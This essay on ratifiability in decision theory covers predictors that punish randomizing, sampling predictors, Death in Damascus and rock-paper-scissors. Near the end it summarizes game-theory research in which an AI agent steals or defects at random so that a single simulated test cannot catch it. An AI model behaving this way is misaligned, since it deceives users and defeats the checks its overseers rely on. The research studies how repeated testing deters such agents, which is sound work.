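1. Represent each act by its list of probabilities. With two pure acts, the possible lists form a line segment, and with three they form a triangle. In general they form a closed and bounded set without holes or dents, so that a mixture of any two members is also a member.
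2. Let g(x, y) be the expected value of act y for an agent who is sure of doing x. This is Σ P(s | x) × u(y(s)), the quantity that the ratifiability test compares. The two assumptions make g continuous, so a small change in x or y makes only a small change in g.
3. Let f(x) be the set of acts that look best to an agent who is sure of x. Because g is continuous and the set of acts is closed and bounded, there is always at least one such act. Because randomizing is free, any mixture of two acts that tie for best is also one of the best.
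4. Continuity also gives f a closed graph. If a series of acts x₁, x₂, … approaches x, and best replies to them approach y, then y is a best reply to x.
5. Kakutani's theorem says that any f with these properties has a fixed point, an act x that belongs to f(x). Such an act looks best to an agent who is sure of it, so it is ratifiable.

With the red and blue boxes, f gives red when α is below 1/2 and blue when it is above 1/2. At 1/2 every act is a best reply, including the even mixture, which is therefore the fixed point. In Nash's proof, x lists the strategies of all the players and f gives each player's best replies to the others. Halpern models only one agent and represents the predictor by the probabilities of the states given the agent's act.

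### When randomizing is evidence

Harper noticed that the probabilities given a mixed act might not be a mixture of the probabilities given the acts it mixes. Skyrms warned in a footnote that the Mean Demon might be able to predict whether the agent will randomize. Halpern turns this possibility into a counterexample by changing one rule, so that the predictor puts the $1,000 in the red box if he foresees that the agent will randomize, whatever the odds.

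| If she is sure of | The money is in | Red is worth | Blue is worth | Her policy is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking red | The blue box | $0 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Taking blue | The red box | $1,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Taking red with probability α, where 0 < α < 1 | The red box | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 × α |

An agent who is sure of taking one color would rather take the other. An agent who is sure of randomizing would rather take red, since $1,000 is more than $1,000 × α for every α below 1. So no option is ratifiable. The same preferences result with a less accurate predictor, provided he identifies each kind of policy correctly more than half the time.

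Randomizing still carries no penalty in this version, but the assumption about evidence fails. Under that assumption, the predictor would put the money in the red box with probability 1 − α, but here it puts the money there for certain. The proof breaks down because the best replies do not have a closed graph. As α rises towards 1, red remains the only best reply, but at α = 1 the best reply jumps to blue. A sampling predictor could not produce this jump, because a limited number of trial choices cannot reliably distinguish a policy of almost always taking red from one of always taking it.

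This predictor does not penalize randomizing. An agent who takes red with a probability of 0.99 can expect $990, nearly twice the most she could expect from using a device under the original rule. But she cannot ratify this policy, because once she is sure she will follow it, she knows that she should drop the device and take red. EDT also has trouble with the case, because it ranks 0.99 above 0.9 and 0.999 above 0.99 but values taking red for certain at nothing, so no policy is best. Nozick's rule for Newcomb's problem does penalize randomizing, but two-boxing is still ratifiable under it.

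A predictor can also violate the assumption without paying special attention to randomizing. Suppose he puts the money in the box the agent is less likely to take, and in the red box if the chances are even. If she will take red with probability 0.51, she knows the money is in the blue box. If she will take red with probability 0.5, she knows it is in the red box. At every α, she would prefer one box outright. Ratifiability fails because the predictor's response jumps at even odds. This is why the man in Damascus needed an assumption about how Death breaks ties.

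A mixed act may be ratifiable and still be a terrible choice. Suppose again that Death waits in both cities if he foresees a coin toss. Going straight to either city would give the man a 1 percent chance of survival, but neither choice is ratifiable. If the man is sure he will toss the coin, Death is in both cities and every option is worth 0. No option is then better than tossing the coin, so tossing it is ratifiable. Harper's rule would have the man reject going straight to either city and toss the coin, giving up his 1 percent chance of survival for certain death.

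### When randomizing has a cost

Skyrms raised a different worry in the same footnote, which is that randomizing might cost enough to make a pure act preferable. For ratifiability, the cost does not have to be large. As Halpern reports, Richter showed in *Rationality Revisited* (1984) that ratifiable acts may not exist when randomizing has a cost. The averaging argument explains why. If c is the cost of using the device, and "mix" is the act of choosing a with probability α and b otherwise, then

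U(mix | mix) = αU(a | mix) + (1 − α)U(b | mix) − c

Even if randomizing were free, the mixed act could at most equal the better pure act in value, so any positive cost c makes it worth less. No mixed act is therefore ratifiable, and if no pure act is ratifiable either, there is no ratifiable option. The man in Damascus may still have a reason to pay for his coin, but he cannot defend the purchase on the grounds that it is ratifiable.

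The same problem arises in games. Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, consider rock-paper-scissors when randomizing lowers a player's payoff. A win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Without the penalty, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability 1/3, and each expects 0. If any player who randomizes loses a small amount ε, whatever odds she uses, then each player expects −ε at the old equilibrium, and either could get 0 by switching to always playing rock.

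No other pair of strategies is an equilibrium either, however small the charge ε is. Suppose one player randomizes. Given her opponent's strategy, her expected payoff before the charge is an average of the expected payoffs of pure acts, so some pure act does at least as well, and playing it also avoids the charge. Neither player can therefore randomize in equilibrium. If both play pure acts, at least one of them fails to win and would do better by switching to the move that beats her opponent's.

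Halpern and Pass base this argument on the pure act that beats the opponent's most likely move. That act is not always good enough. Against an opponent who plays rock 39 percent of the time, paper 40 percent and scissors 21 percent, it is scissors, which has an expected payoff of only 0.01, compared with 0.18 for paper. The result still holds because some pure act is always at least as good as the mixture.

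They get the same result without penalizing randomness itself. Suppose the first 10,000 steps of computation don't reduce a player's payoff but later steps do, and she can randomize only by tossing a fair coin. After T tosses, every probability she can produce is a whole number divided by 2 to the power T, which is never exactly 1/3. She can toss twice, play rock on two heads, paper on heads then tails and scissors on tails then heads, and start again on two tails. This gives each move a probability of exactly 1/3 if she is willing to keep going as long as necessary, but no fixed number of tosses is sure to be enough, so there is again no equilibrium.

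The players can still come very close by stopping after 10,000 tosses and playing rock if every toss was tails. Halpern and Pass call such a pair of strategies an ε-equilibrium, in which neither player could gain more than ε by switching, and they suggest that people may not bother to switch for so little. A ratificationist could relax her requirement in the same way. If the device for choosing between the original red and blue boxes costs $1, an agent who is sure of using it expects $499 and would expect $500 from taking either box outright. She would expect to gain only $1 by switching, compared with $1,000 if she takes a box without the device.

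Relaxing the requirement helps less when the problem lies in the evidence. If the predictor puts the money in the red box whenever he predicts that the agent will randomize, she can still reduce her expected regret to $1 by taking red with probability 0.999. But if he puts it in the box she is less likely to take, and in the red box when the chances are even, every policy leaves an expected regret of at least $500, which is too much for any small allowance to make acceptable.

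Halpern and Pass also prove that an equilibrium exists when randomizing does not itself lower a player's payoff and each player chooses among finitely many deterministic programs. One way to justify the assumption about randomizing comes from the game theorist Robert Aumann, who holds that each player performs a pure act and the probabilities describe what the other players believe about it, so nobody has to randomize. This may suit opponents who are uncertain about each other, but it does not help the man in Damascus, because Death can foresee a pure act.

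### Whether such cases are pathological

Harper knows that his rule sometimes leaves an agent with no permissible option. He regards cases without a ratifiable act as "genuinely pathological" and is content for CDT to make no recommendation in them.

Halpern answers that a penalty for randomizing is not pathological, because randomizing takes mental effort. People find it hard to produce random sequences, and he notes that champions at rock-paper-scissors tournaments clearly do not choose each move with equal probability, since they could not expect to beat anyone that way. The champions are weak evidence that randomizing takes effort, because a player who believes she can predict her opponent has a reason not to randomize even if it is effortless. But Halpern needs only a slight penalty, and even taking a coin out of one's pocket requires a little effort. His example of a predictor who responds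 to randomizing is easier for Harper to dismiss, since people rarely encounter such predictors.

Weirich (1986), in *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*, objects to Harper's reply even if the cases are rare. He considers agents who cannot randomize, perhaps because their world is deterministic, or who face a heavy penalty for doing so. In his version of Death in Damascus, being caught is worse in one city than in the other, and he thinks it is plainly rational to choose the city where it is less bad. In the shell game without a randomizing device, he thinks it is rational to take shell 3 and get $20. But ratificationism recommends nothing in Death in Damascus and recommends taking ten cents in the shell game.

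Weirich therefore weakens the requirement. An unratifiable option is still acceptable if pursuing improvements is futile. This is so when, from any option that looks better, the agent can return to the original through a series of switches, each to an option that looks at least as good given that she has chosen the current one. Among the acceptable options, she should choose the one with the highest expected value given that she chooses it. Suppose she can take the red box, take the blue box or toss a fair coin, and that the predictor puts the money in the red box if he foresees the coin. She can switch from red to blue and back, and from the coin to red and back, so all three options are acceptable. The coin is worth $500 and the others nothing, so she should toss it. If Death waits in both cities for people who toss coins, then under Weirich's rule the man should choose a city without tossing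 his coin, which keeps his 1 percent chance of survival.

Other causal decision theorists give up the ratifiability requirement altogether. Joyce (2012), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, holds that an agent can rationally choose something she knows she will regret, provided it maximizes expected utility given beliefs that reflect all her evidence about what her acts are likely to cause. Skyrms similarly holds that an agent who sees that her problem has no ratifiable solution may as well take the act with the highest current expected utility and accept the regret. Halpern agrees with Joyce, so he does not regard the lack of ratifiable acts as a serious problem for his own view of rational choice. He thinks that those who make ratifiability a condition of rationality still need to explain what an agent should do when randomizing carries a penalty.

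## The objection that a predictor should not respond to randomizing

Halpern's counterexample leaves a ratificationist with no acceptable choice because the predictor reacts whenever the agent randomizes. One answer is that decision theory should exclude such predictors because they are unfair. *How to formalize predictors* was online as a forum post by July 2018, and its author argued for this restriction in an exchange with Oesterheld in early 2021.

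### Punishing a theory and punishing a coin

The exchange began when Oesterheld remarked that a seller could leave all her boxes empty for any buyer she expects to randomize. The post's author found this unsatisfying, and held that problems in decision theory may let a predictor foresee which box an agent will take, but should not let him foresee that she will randomize or feel wistful as she takes it.

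The author compared such a predictor with one who punishes people for the theory they follow. Suppose a predictor pays $1,000 to everyone except followers of EDT, who get nothing whatever they do. They end up poorer, but no advice from EDT could have prevented this, because the payment does not depend on their acts. Anyone can set the same trap for CDT or any other theory, so losing money in it is no evidence that a theory gives bad advice. The author thought that punishing people for randomizing was unfair in the same way, but admitted that the line between fair and unfair problems was partly a matter of mathematical taste.

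Oesterheld agreed that a theory need not do well when a predictor punishes people for following it. But he noted that causal decision theorists also call Newcomb's problem unfair, and still believe that CDT gives the right advice there. A theory may still have to recommend a choice in an unfair problem, even if its followers' low earnings there don't count against it.

The two punishments also differ in whether the agent can avoid them. An agent who would lose money by tossing a coin can avoid the loss by not tossing it, whereas a follower of EDT in the trap above gets nothing whichever act she chooses. A later forum post, *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, draws a similar distinction for functional decision theory (FDT), which tells an agent to choose as if she were settling what her decision procedure does wherever it operates, including in a predictor's simulation of her. Suppose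 that Scots tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem and the English tend to take both, and that a predictor uses only nationality to make his forecast. A Scot cannot change her nationality by taking both boxes, so she should take both. The post gives the same advice if Scots take one box because they follow something like FDT and the predictor detects the theory without tracking what its followers will do. If he simulates her decision, however, her policy affects his forecast and she should take one box.

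By this test, a predictor who punishes randomizing is closer to the simulator, because he would have made a different forecast if the agent had a different policy. The agent therefore has something to decide, and we can expect a theory of rational choice to help her.

Another participant in the 2021 discussion defended the restriction with the example of a mathematics exam that gives marks for neat working as well as for the answer. A student may solve the problem on scrap paper first and then decide what working to hand in, so the working becomes part of what she chooses. In general, if payoffs depend on both a decision and the process that led to it, one can treat the process as part of the decision and ask what further process to use to make that larger decision.

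The participant meant this as a reason not to judge decision processes by their rewards. But when applied to the coin, it makes tossing an act like any other. The man in Damascus can stay, leave or toss, and each option has its own consequences. Everyone in the dispute allows predictors to respond to acts, so on this description Death may respond to a toss. This description also removes the assumption that Halpern's theorem relies on, because the result of choosing to toss need no longer be an average of the results of staying and leaving.

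### What a predictor learns about a coin-tosser

If Bob will toss a fair coin to decide between one box and two, what does a predictor know about him? *How to formalize predictors* gives three possible answers:

1. He knows that Bob has even odds of taking one box or two.
2. He receives a forecast, such as "Bob will take one box", drawn at random with the same odds as Bob's decision but independently of it.
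3. He receives a forecast that is guaranteed to match what Bob does.

The first describes a policy-reading predictor. The second describes a sampling predictor, who learns only a finite number of trial choices drawn from Bob's policy, in this case one. The third predictor can foresee how the coin will land, so for him the coin is not a randomizing device.

Let p be the probability that Bob takes one box. With a single sample, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability p, whatever Bob later does. Bob's expected winnings are

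p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000

Under the proportional rule, the predictor puts in a share of the million equal to p. This gives the same formula, so Bob again does best by being certain to take one box. The only difference is that if he tosses a fair coin, a sampling predictor puts in the full million half the time, while a proportional predictor puts in half a million every time.

The third kind of predictor gives Bob $1,000,000 whenever he takes one box and $1,000 whenever he takes both, so the formula is the same. The second and third answers give different results in Death in Damascus, where a fair coin saves the man half the time if Death goes by a single sample, but never if Death foresees the actual choice.

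For a predictor who knows the odds, everything depends on how he uses them. The post's example is a rule that fills the opaque box unless Bob is certain to take both. As long as p is above 0, his expected winnings are

$1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000

If p is 0.5, he can expect $1,000,500, and if it is 0.01, he can expect $1,000,990. No policy is best, because he can always do better by lowering p further without reaching 0, but at 0 the box is empty and he gets $1,000.

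The post's author rejected the first model partly for this reason and partly because it makes the game tree, the diagram of every possible sequence of moves, unreasonably large. The predictor could react differently to each of the infinitely many values of p, so each value would need its own branch. The author rejected the third model because the predictor's job would be too hard if the predictor had to foresee both Bob's thinking and every source of chance he might use.

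That leaves sampling, which lets us remove the predictor from the problem. Instead, Bob answers the question "one box or two?" twice. His first answer determines whether the box is full, and his second determines what he takes. He can't tell the two occasions apart, so he must answer with the same probabilities on both. Game theorists call a set of such indistinguishable occasions an information set, and already have methods for analysing a single player who forgets his earlier moves.

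Oesterheld did not see why any of this should decide which problems a theory must handle. Nobody has to draw a game tree, and a problem can be awkward to write down without being unfair. If a problem has no best policy, a theory can still rank the available policies correctly, or its supporters can limit their claims to problems that have one. He was more sympathetic to the complaint that the third predictor works too hard, if it means that agents can easily avoid being predicted in practice, but he still wanted a theory that did not rely on this. The author answered, "I guess I just like game theory", and explained that problems with sampling always have solutions, while those with policy-reading predictors may not.

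A participant in the later discussion thought that an unpredictable device made the problem incoherent. If a predictor can forecast Alice's decisions with 99 percent accuracy, she cannot also make them using a device whose results he cannot foresee. This is correct if the 99 percent is meant to include decisions she leaves to the device. But a predictor who penalizes randomizing only needs to forecast that she will use the device.

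The same participant was happier with predictors who know the agent's odds and respond to them, for example by putting gold in a box only if she is less than 50 percent likely to choose it. Although such a rule does not refer to coins, an agent can still lose out by tossing one. Suppose the predictor applies the rule separately to the red and blue boxes, with $1,000 as the prize. An agent who tosses a fair coin gets nothing, because both boxes are empty. An agent who takes red with a probability of 0.51 can expect $490, because the blue box is full and she takes it 49 percent of the time.

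### Why a limited sample leaves a ratifiable policy

To support the claim that problems with sampling have solutions, Oesterheld cited in the discussion a theorem that he had proved with Bell and colleagues. They consider decisions in which the rewards depend on the agent's policy as well as on what she does, and prove that a ratifiable policy exists whenever the agent has finitely many acts and the problem is continuous. A problem is continuous if a small change in her probabilities can make only a small change in the rewards she should expect from each act and, in a series of decisions, in what situation she will face next.

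If the predictor sees only a limited sample of choices, the probability of each of his responses must change smoothly with the agent's probabilities. Suppose that an agent takes the red box with probability α and that the predictor draws three trial choices. He sees red, red and blue, in that order, with probability α × α × (1 − α). The probability of every other record has a similar formula, so it also changes smoothly with α. Since his response can depend only on the record, the probability of each response changes smoothly too, even if he responds very differently to different records. A predictor who knows α exactly can respond smoothly, as he does when he fills the box in proportion to α, but he can also do one thing when α is 0.999999 and something else when it is 1.

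Bell and colleagues think continuity is realistic even for a predictor who has an agent's source code. Calculating the exact probabilities from the code may be infeasible, but the predictor can always run it repeatedly to estimate them. They also warn that problems without continuity may have no best policy or no ratifiable one, and that these failures can occur separately. If the predictor fills the opaque box unless Bob is certain to take both, no policy is best, yet taking both is ratifiable, because someone who is sure of taking both knows the opaque box is empty and prefers to have the extra $1,000.

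Their theorem covers cases that Halpern's does not. Halpern assumed that the evidence provided by a mixed act is a weighted average of the evidence provided by the acts it mixes. This holds when the evidence is a single sample, since a policy of taking red with probability α produces a red sample with probability α. It fails for two samples, because both are red with probability α². Their theorem requires continuity instead, a weaker condition that α² satisfies.

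But neither theorem shows that a ratifiable policy is a good one. In Newcomb's problem with a single sample, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes, which yields $1,000, although always taking one box would yield $1,000,000. Bell and colleagues also describe a coordination game in which two players each choose a or b. They get 2 each if both choose a, 1 each if both choose b, and nothing if they differ. If the other player draws his choice from the agent's own policy, she has three ratifiable policies: always choosing a, always choosing b, and choosing a with probability 1/3. The mixture gives her an expected reward of 2/3, less than either pure policy.

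### Adding samples one at a time

The red and blue boxes show how the number of samples matters. In the version that defeats ratificationism, the predictor puts $1,000 in the blue box if the agent is certain to take red, and in the red box if she is certain to take blue or will randomize. Suppose instead that he draws n trial choices from her policy and puts the money in the blue box only if all of them are red. The following calculation is not from Halpern or from Bell and colleagues.

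If she takes red with probability α, all n samples are red with probability αⁿ. The blue box is then worth $1,000 × αⁿ to her, and the red box $1,000 × (1 − αⁿ). As in the earlier versions, neither pure act is ratifiable, and a mixed act is ratifiable only if it makes the boxes equally valuable:

αⁿ = 1/2, so α = 2^(−1/n)

With one sample, she should take red with probability 0.5, with two about 0.71, and with ten about 0.93. At each of these probabilities, the predictor is equally likely to put the money in either box.

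The policy that earns the most is different. Her expected winnings are

$1,000 × [α(1 − αⁿ) + (1 − α)αⁿ]

The first term covers the cases where she takes the red box and finds the money in it, and the second covers the cases where she finds it in the blue box.

| Samples drawn | Ratifiable probability of red | Expected winnings | Most profitable probability of red | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
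| 1 | 0.5 | $500 | 0.5 | $500 |
| 2 | 0.71 | $500 | 0.61 | $528 |
| 10 | 0.93 | $500 | 0.80 | $736 |
| 100 | 0.993 | $500 | 0.955 | $946 |
| Exact odds known | None | None | None | Can approach $1,000 |

As the predictor draws more samples, the ratifiable probability approaches 1 but never reaches it, because for any number of samples some policy with α below 1 gives him an even chance of seeing only red. If he knows α exactly, no such policy exists, because the probability that the money is in the blue box is 0 for every α below 1 and 1 when α is 1, so it is never 1/2.

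Limiting the predictor to samples thus gives the ratificationist a permissible policy, but that policy earns her $500 every time, even when she could have earned nearly twice as much. The restriction answers the objection that ratificationism gives no guidance in Halpern's case, but not the objection that it prevents an agent from profiting by her coin, a problem that more samples make worse.

### How a sampling predictor can punish a coin

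Someone might hope that a predictor who sees only samples could not punish people for randomizing. Two samples are enough for him to try. Suppose that Death draws two trial choices from the man's policy. If they agree, he waits in that city, and if they differ, he waits in both. A man who goes to Damascus with probability r then survives with probability

r²(1 − r) + (1 − r)²r = r(1 − r)

In the first term, both samples are Damascus and the man goes to Aleppo. In the second, both are Aleppo and he goes to Damascus. A fair coin gives him a 1/4 chance of survival, compared with 1/2 when Death draws a single sample.

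With ten samples and the same rule, a fair coin saves him only about once in a thousand times, because ten tosses almost never agree. He would do better to choose one city with probability 10/11. Death would then see ten matching samples about 39 percent of the time, and the man would survive about 3.5 percent of the time. Yet the fair coin is the only ratifiable policy, because if he favors either city, Death is more likely to be waiting only there than only in the other, so he would rather go to the other.

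This problem is continuous, and Death learns only what the man does in a finite number of trials, so the problem meets the standard of fairness that the post's author proposed. Yet Death's rule penalizes randomizing almost as severely as a rule based on exact knowledge would. A predictor allowed any finite number of samples can learn the agent's odds as precisely as he likes. The restriction only prevents him from reliably telling certainty from every degree of near-certainty.

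Even this limit depends on how the agent values outcomes. The theorem assumes that she maximizes expected utility in the usual way, so a small enough chance of a bad outcome matters very little to her. Oesterheld pointed out that this fails if some outcomes have lexical priority, meaning that they outrank all others. An agent with such preferences would refuse any amount of money in exchange for even a tiny increase in the chance of the worst outcome. The predictor could then draw two samples and impose a punishment of this higher rank if they differ.

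This can remove every ratifiable policy. Suppose the predictor puts the punishment in the blue box when the samples differ, and puts $1,000 in the box they do not name when they agree. If an agent takes red with probability α, the samples differ with probability 2α(1 − α), which is above 0 for any mixture. If she is sure of randomizing, she therefore prefers the red box, however small the risk in the blue one. If she is sure of taking red, she prefers blue, where the money is, and if she is sure of taking blue, she prefers red, so no option is ratifiable. The punishment has to depend on which box she takes, because otherwise it would give her no reason to prefer either.

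With ordinary preferences, the same threat matters less as α approaches 1, because the probability of a loss equivalent to $1 million falls until the prospect of $1,000 outweighs it. It is doubtful that anyone has lexical preferences, since they would have to refuse any gain that raised the risk of the worst outcome even slightly. But the example shows that limiting what the predictor can learn does not guarantee a ratifiable policy.

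### Whether an agent's odds are part of her behaviour

Oesterheld's main reply was that the probabilities with which an agent acts are behaviour, unlike the theory she follows or the way she does arithmetic. If she may randomize, she chooses a probability distribution over the possible acts, so a predictor who responds to that distribution is responding to her choice. He was willing to exclude penalties for randomness that does not affect what she does, such as tossing a coin to decide which box's expected value to calculate first and then taking the more valuable box however the coin lands.

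One could object that nobody can observe a distribution in a single choice. A woman who takes the red box with probability 0.99 usually does what she would have done if she had been certain to take it. One can see her policy only over many choices, or in what she would have done if the device had come out differently. But this does not help the post's author, because a predictor who draws samples also responds to choices that she never makes in the actual problem. Both sides allow the predictor to use facts about what she would do, and disagree only about how precisely he may know them.

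Oesterheld added that CDT and EDT can rank distributions just as easily as they rank a short list of acts. Abrupt changes in the predictor's response do not prevent this, but they are a problem for ratificationism, which requires a policy that is a best reply to itself. Such a policy may not exist when the response changes abruptly. Oesterheld did not find ratificationism plausible, so he saw no reason to exclude the predictors that refute it.

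His reply is not quite as favourable to EDT as it sounds, since no policy is best under EDT against Halpern's predictor. There can be no best option even without a predictor or coin, for example if someone offers to pay a person as many dollars as the number she names. EDT still ranks naming a million above naming a thousand. A ratificationist who faces Halpern's predictor must reject both taking red with probability 0.5 and taking it with probability 0.999, and she cannot use her theory to see that one is much better than the other.

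The last reply was that people do predict whether others will randomize, and treat them differently because of it. One participant in the discussion observed that if someone is watching and will disapprove of a decision made by chance, tossing a coin is an extra option with its own consequences. Another suggested that regulators might be unable to choose among untested vaccines at random, because a random choice would feel frightening and claiming a reason before there was evidence would undermine their authority. They would therefore choose nothing until they had a good reason. Neither example requires a supernatural predictor, but both are suggestions rather than documented cases.

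There is better evidence that people respond to policies in general. Bell and colleagues cite reports that human drivers bully cautious self-driving cars. A manufacturer might test careful driving by having a few cars choose at random each morning whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers would not know which style a car had chosen, so they would treat it the same either way, and careful driving might look safer and only slightly slower. Once such cars were common and known to always drive carefully, some drivers would cut in front of them more often, making the cars' journeys slower and less safe than the test had suggested. These drivers would be reacting to the cars' known policy, and their reaction would affect the results of careful driving whether or not anyone considered it fair.

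## Whether the fact of randomizing can be hidden

To punish an agent for randomizing, a predictor must first know or guess that she will randomize. An agent may therefore hope to hide her plan to randomize, even if she accepts that such predictors are fair. One obvious method is to flip one coin to determine whether to use a second coin to make the choice.

### A private coin

Suppose, as in the regress, that the man in Damascus first tosses a private coin that lands heads with probability r. On heads he consults a fair main coin, and on tails he stays in Damascus. If Death has to guess whether the man will consult the main coin, his best guess is the likelier answer, which is right with probability r or 1 − r, whichever is larger. When r is 1/2, Death can do no better than chance.

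This can improve the man's chance of escaping. Suppose Death waits in both cities if he guesses that the man will consult the main coin, and only in Damascus if he guesses that the man will not. If r is 0.49, Death guesses that the man will not consult it. The man then escapes if he does consult the coin and it selects Aleppo, which has a probability of 0.49 × 0.5 = 0.245. He would have no chance of escaping if he used the main coin alone, and a 1 percent chance if he used no coin.

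The trick works only because Death's rule applies to one particular coin. A Death who reads the man's policy doesn't need to guess how the private coin will land. If he waits in both cities whenever the man might go to either, the man dies for any r above 0. Nozick's rule also covers the private coin, because tossing it counts as conscious randomizing.

If the man instead tosses the private coin early, before Death makes his forecast, Death could tell whether he is going to consult the main coin or stay, and so would know the result of the toss. Death would still know the odds of a toss made after the forecast.

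### When prediction has a price

The timing of a toss also matters in games where one player can simulate another. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) let one player pay to learn exactly what the other will do. They have AI systems in mind, since anyone with a program's source code can run a copy of it. In their main example, Alice considers letting an AI assistant manage her savings of $100,000. If it cooperates, she and its maker each earn $25,000. If it defects, she loses her savings and the maker gains $150,000. Without simulation, she refuses. If she can pay $7,000 to find out what the assistant will do, there is an equilibrium in which it defects 7 percent of the time and she checks five times out of six. Her expected gain is then $16,250, and the maker's is $25,000.

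Flipping a coin would not hide the assistant's plans from Alice, because she learns the act itself. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. Bob now sends a robot with a randomizing device, and Alice can pay to learn the robot's odds of taking each action, but not how the device will come out. She is a policy-reading predictor only if she pays.

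They illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors. If Bob sends a robot that plays each move with probability 1/3, Alice learns those odds but gains nothing from knowing them. If Bob instead picks at random among a robot that always plays rock, one that always plays paper and one that always plays scissors, Alice discovers which he sent and beats it every time. Bob's overall odds are the same in both cases, but the first robot picks its move at random after Alice looks, while Bob picks among the three robots before she looks.

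In a trust game, openly randomizing can destroy the cooperation that simulation made possible. Suppose Alice and Bob each earn $20,000 if she lends him $100,000 and his robot cooperates, but the robot can also steal the loan. Simulating costs her $2,000. If Bob planned to send a robot that always cooperates, he would be tempted to send one that cooperates 99 percent of the time, since Alice would still lend after seeing its odds. He can go down to 5/6, where a loan is worth nothing to her:

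5/6 × $20,000 − 1/6 × $100,000 = $0

Alice then could not recover the cost of simulating, so she doesn't simulate, and without simulation she refuses to lend. Kovařík and colleagues prove a general version of this result for games in which the simulated player sees the simulator's move before acting and never chooses a response when another would be better for both players. In such games, letting the simulator learn the odds preserves every equilibrium of the original game and never adds one that is better for both players.

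The result changes if Alice can also lend on safer terms, under which she and Bob each earn $10,000 if the robot cooperates and she loses only $25,000 to him if it defects. Bob now has a reason to keep the robot's cooperation rate from falling below about 88 percent, because Alice would then switch to the safer terms and he would earn less. At 88 percent, the full loan is worth about $5,900 to her, which is more than simulating costs. In equilibrium with these payoffs, Bob usually sends this robot but sends one that always defects 8 percent of the time. Alice simulates about 31 percent of the time and otherwise lends on the safer terms without simulating. Bob's private randomizing stays hidden only because simulating costs money and Alice often decides against it.

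Hiding the fact of randomizing may also be pointless. Kovařík and colleagues describe a case in which Bob keeps his profits behind a password. If Alice could predict the exact password, she could steal the money, so Bob would not deal with her. If she can learn only the odds of his choosing each password, a random one is safe even though she knows it is random. They use this case to prove that simulation that reveals only odds can help both players where simulation that reveals acts would not. However, Alice reacts only in ways that serve her own interests. Nozick's predictor penalizes randomizing although he gains nothing by it, and a random password would not protect Bob from someone who would destroy his money on learning that the password was random.

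Later work replaces the policy-reading simulator with one who samples. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) describes an AI agent that can invest a user's money, for a payoff of 1, or steal it, for a payoff of 3. The user first tests the agent once in a simulation that it cannot tell from reality, and if it steals there, it gets nothing. An agent that steals with probability p can expect

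(1 − p) × (1 + 2p)

The expected payoff is highest, at 9/8, when the agent steals with probability p = 1/4, so stealing at random pays slightly better than always investing. One test cannot distinguish an honest agent from one that steals a quarter of the time. With two tests, the first factor of the payoff becomes (1 − p)², and the expected payoff is never above 1, so the agent does best never to steal. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) treats repeated tests as a form of discipline, since they give even an agent with bad aims a reason to behave well most of the time. The user doesn't need to establish whether the agent randomizes, because each extra test raises the chance of catching an agent that steals at random.

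### Chance built into the agent

An agent whose brain is partly random would not need a coin or any other device to randomize. There is some evidence that people's brains are partly random. Castillo, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the flaws in human random generation as local sampling with momentum*, note that people who face the same gambles twice may choose differently the second time. When options have different chances of paying off, people also tend to choose each in proportion to its chance instead of always taking the best. Scholey, Apps and Humphries (2026), in *Stochastic choice drives variability in patch foraging decisions in humans and rats*, attribute variation in when foragers leave a dwindling patch to random choice, although the standard theories give a fixed rule for leaving. An observer cannot easily tell real chance from causes he has failed to measure,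 but suppose that some of this variation is impossible for any predictor to foresee.

The agent would then randomize without having decided to, so there would be no decision to foresee and no regress. But this probably does not give her another option. Suppose that whichever city the man aims for, he ends up in the other with probability 0.1, and that Death goes by a single sample of what the man does. As with the 90:10 coin, the man survives with probability 0.18, whichever city he aims for. The noise improves his chances, but a theory can still guide only his choice of where to aim, and neither aim is ratifiable. If he is sure he will aim for Damascus, he would expect a 0.82 chance of survival from aiming for Aleppo. The two aims are equally good only if the noise sends him to the wrong city half the time, in which case his aim has no effect on where he ends up.

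He might try to make his own choices less predictable. *Heterogeneous Suppression of Sequential Effects in Random Sequence Generation* cites several experiments in which subjects learned how unpredictable to be. But he would have to choose to train, and Death can foresee that choice as easily as the choice to buy a coin.

Even untrained noise may come at predictable moments. *Balancing model-based and memory-free action selection under competitive pressure* reports that players in competitive games turned towards random choice after losing. Players who did so more strongly had less success, although the habit may be a safe default against an opponent who can anticipate any deliberate plan. An opponent who knew that a player had just lost could predict that her next choice would probably be more random than usual, without being able to predict the choice itself.

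If Death could read people's policies and waited in both cities for anyone whose act might vary, he would also catch the man with the noisy brain. That man, unlike one who tosses a coin, could do nothing to avoid the penalty, so his death would not be evidence against the theory he followed.

### How well people hide their choices

If people could randomize well in their heads, they could use an imaginary coin as the private one. The record of the rock-paper-scissors program that Oesterheld and Conitzer cite suggests that many cannot. If a third of its rounds were draws, the program won about 41 percent of rounds and lost about 26 percent, based on its reported record. However, nobody controlled who played against it or how hard they tried.

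Controlled experiments have found similar patterns. *Neural decoding of competitive decision-making in Rock–Paper–Scissors* (Moerel, Grootswagers and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 31 pairs of people played 480 games each. Rock was the favourite move of 52 percent of players, and scissors of only 15 percent. A simple statistical model that predicted each move from the preceding ones did better than chance against most players. *Negative outcomes evoke cyclic irrational decisions in Rock, Paper, Scissors* (Dyson, Wilbiks and colleagues, 2016) reports that players were more likely to change their move after a loss or a draw, and that the move they changed to depended on the result. For example, they tended to switch from rock to scissors after a loss and from rock to paper after a draw.

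Moerel and colleagues also recorded electrical activity from the players' scalps. In the two seconds when players were deciding, before they could press a button, the recordings contained some information about their choice. The analysis averaged several trials together to reduce noise, so it did not show that a single decision can be read as it forms. The result still weakens the assumption that a choice is private until someone acts on it.

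When people are asked only to be random, they avoid repeating themselves and move in steps that are too small. Castillo and colleagues asked participants to produce random heights of British men or women. Only 1.5 percent of answers repeated the one before, whereas shuffling the same answers would have given 4.3 percent, and the average jump between different heights was about half as large as it should have been. Most participants gave a more bell-shaped spread of heights when asked to follow the real distribution than when asked to make all heights equally likely. So they were better at matching the odds roughly than at making each answer independent of the last.

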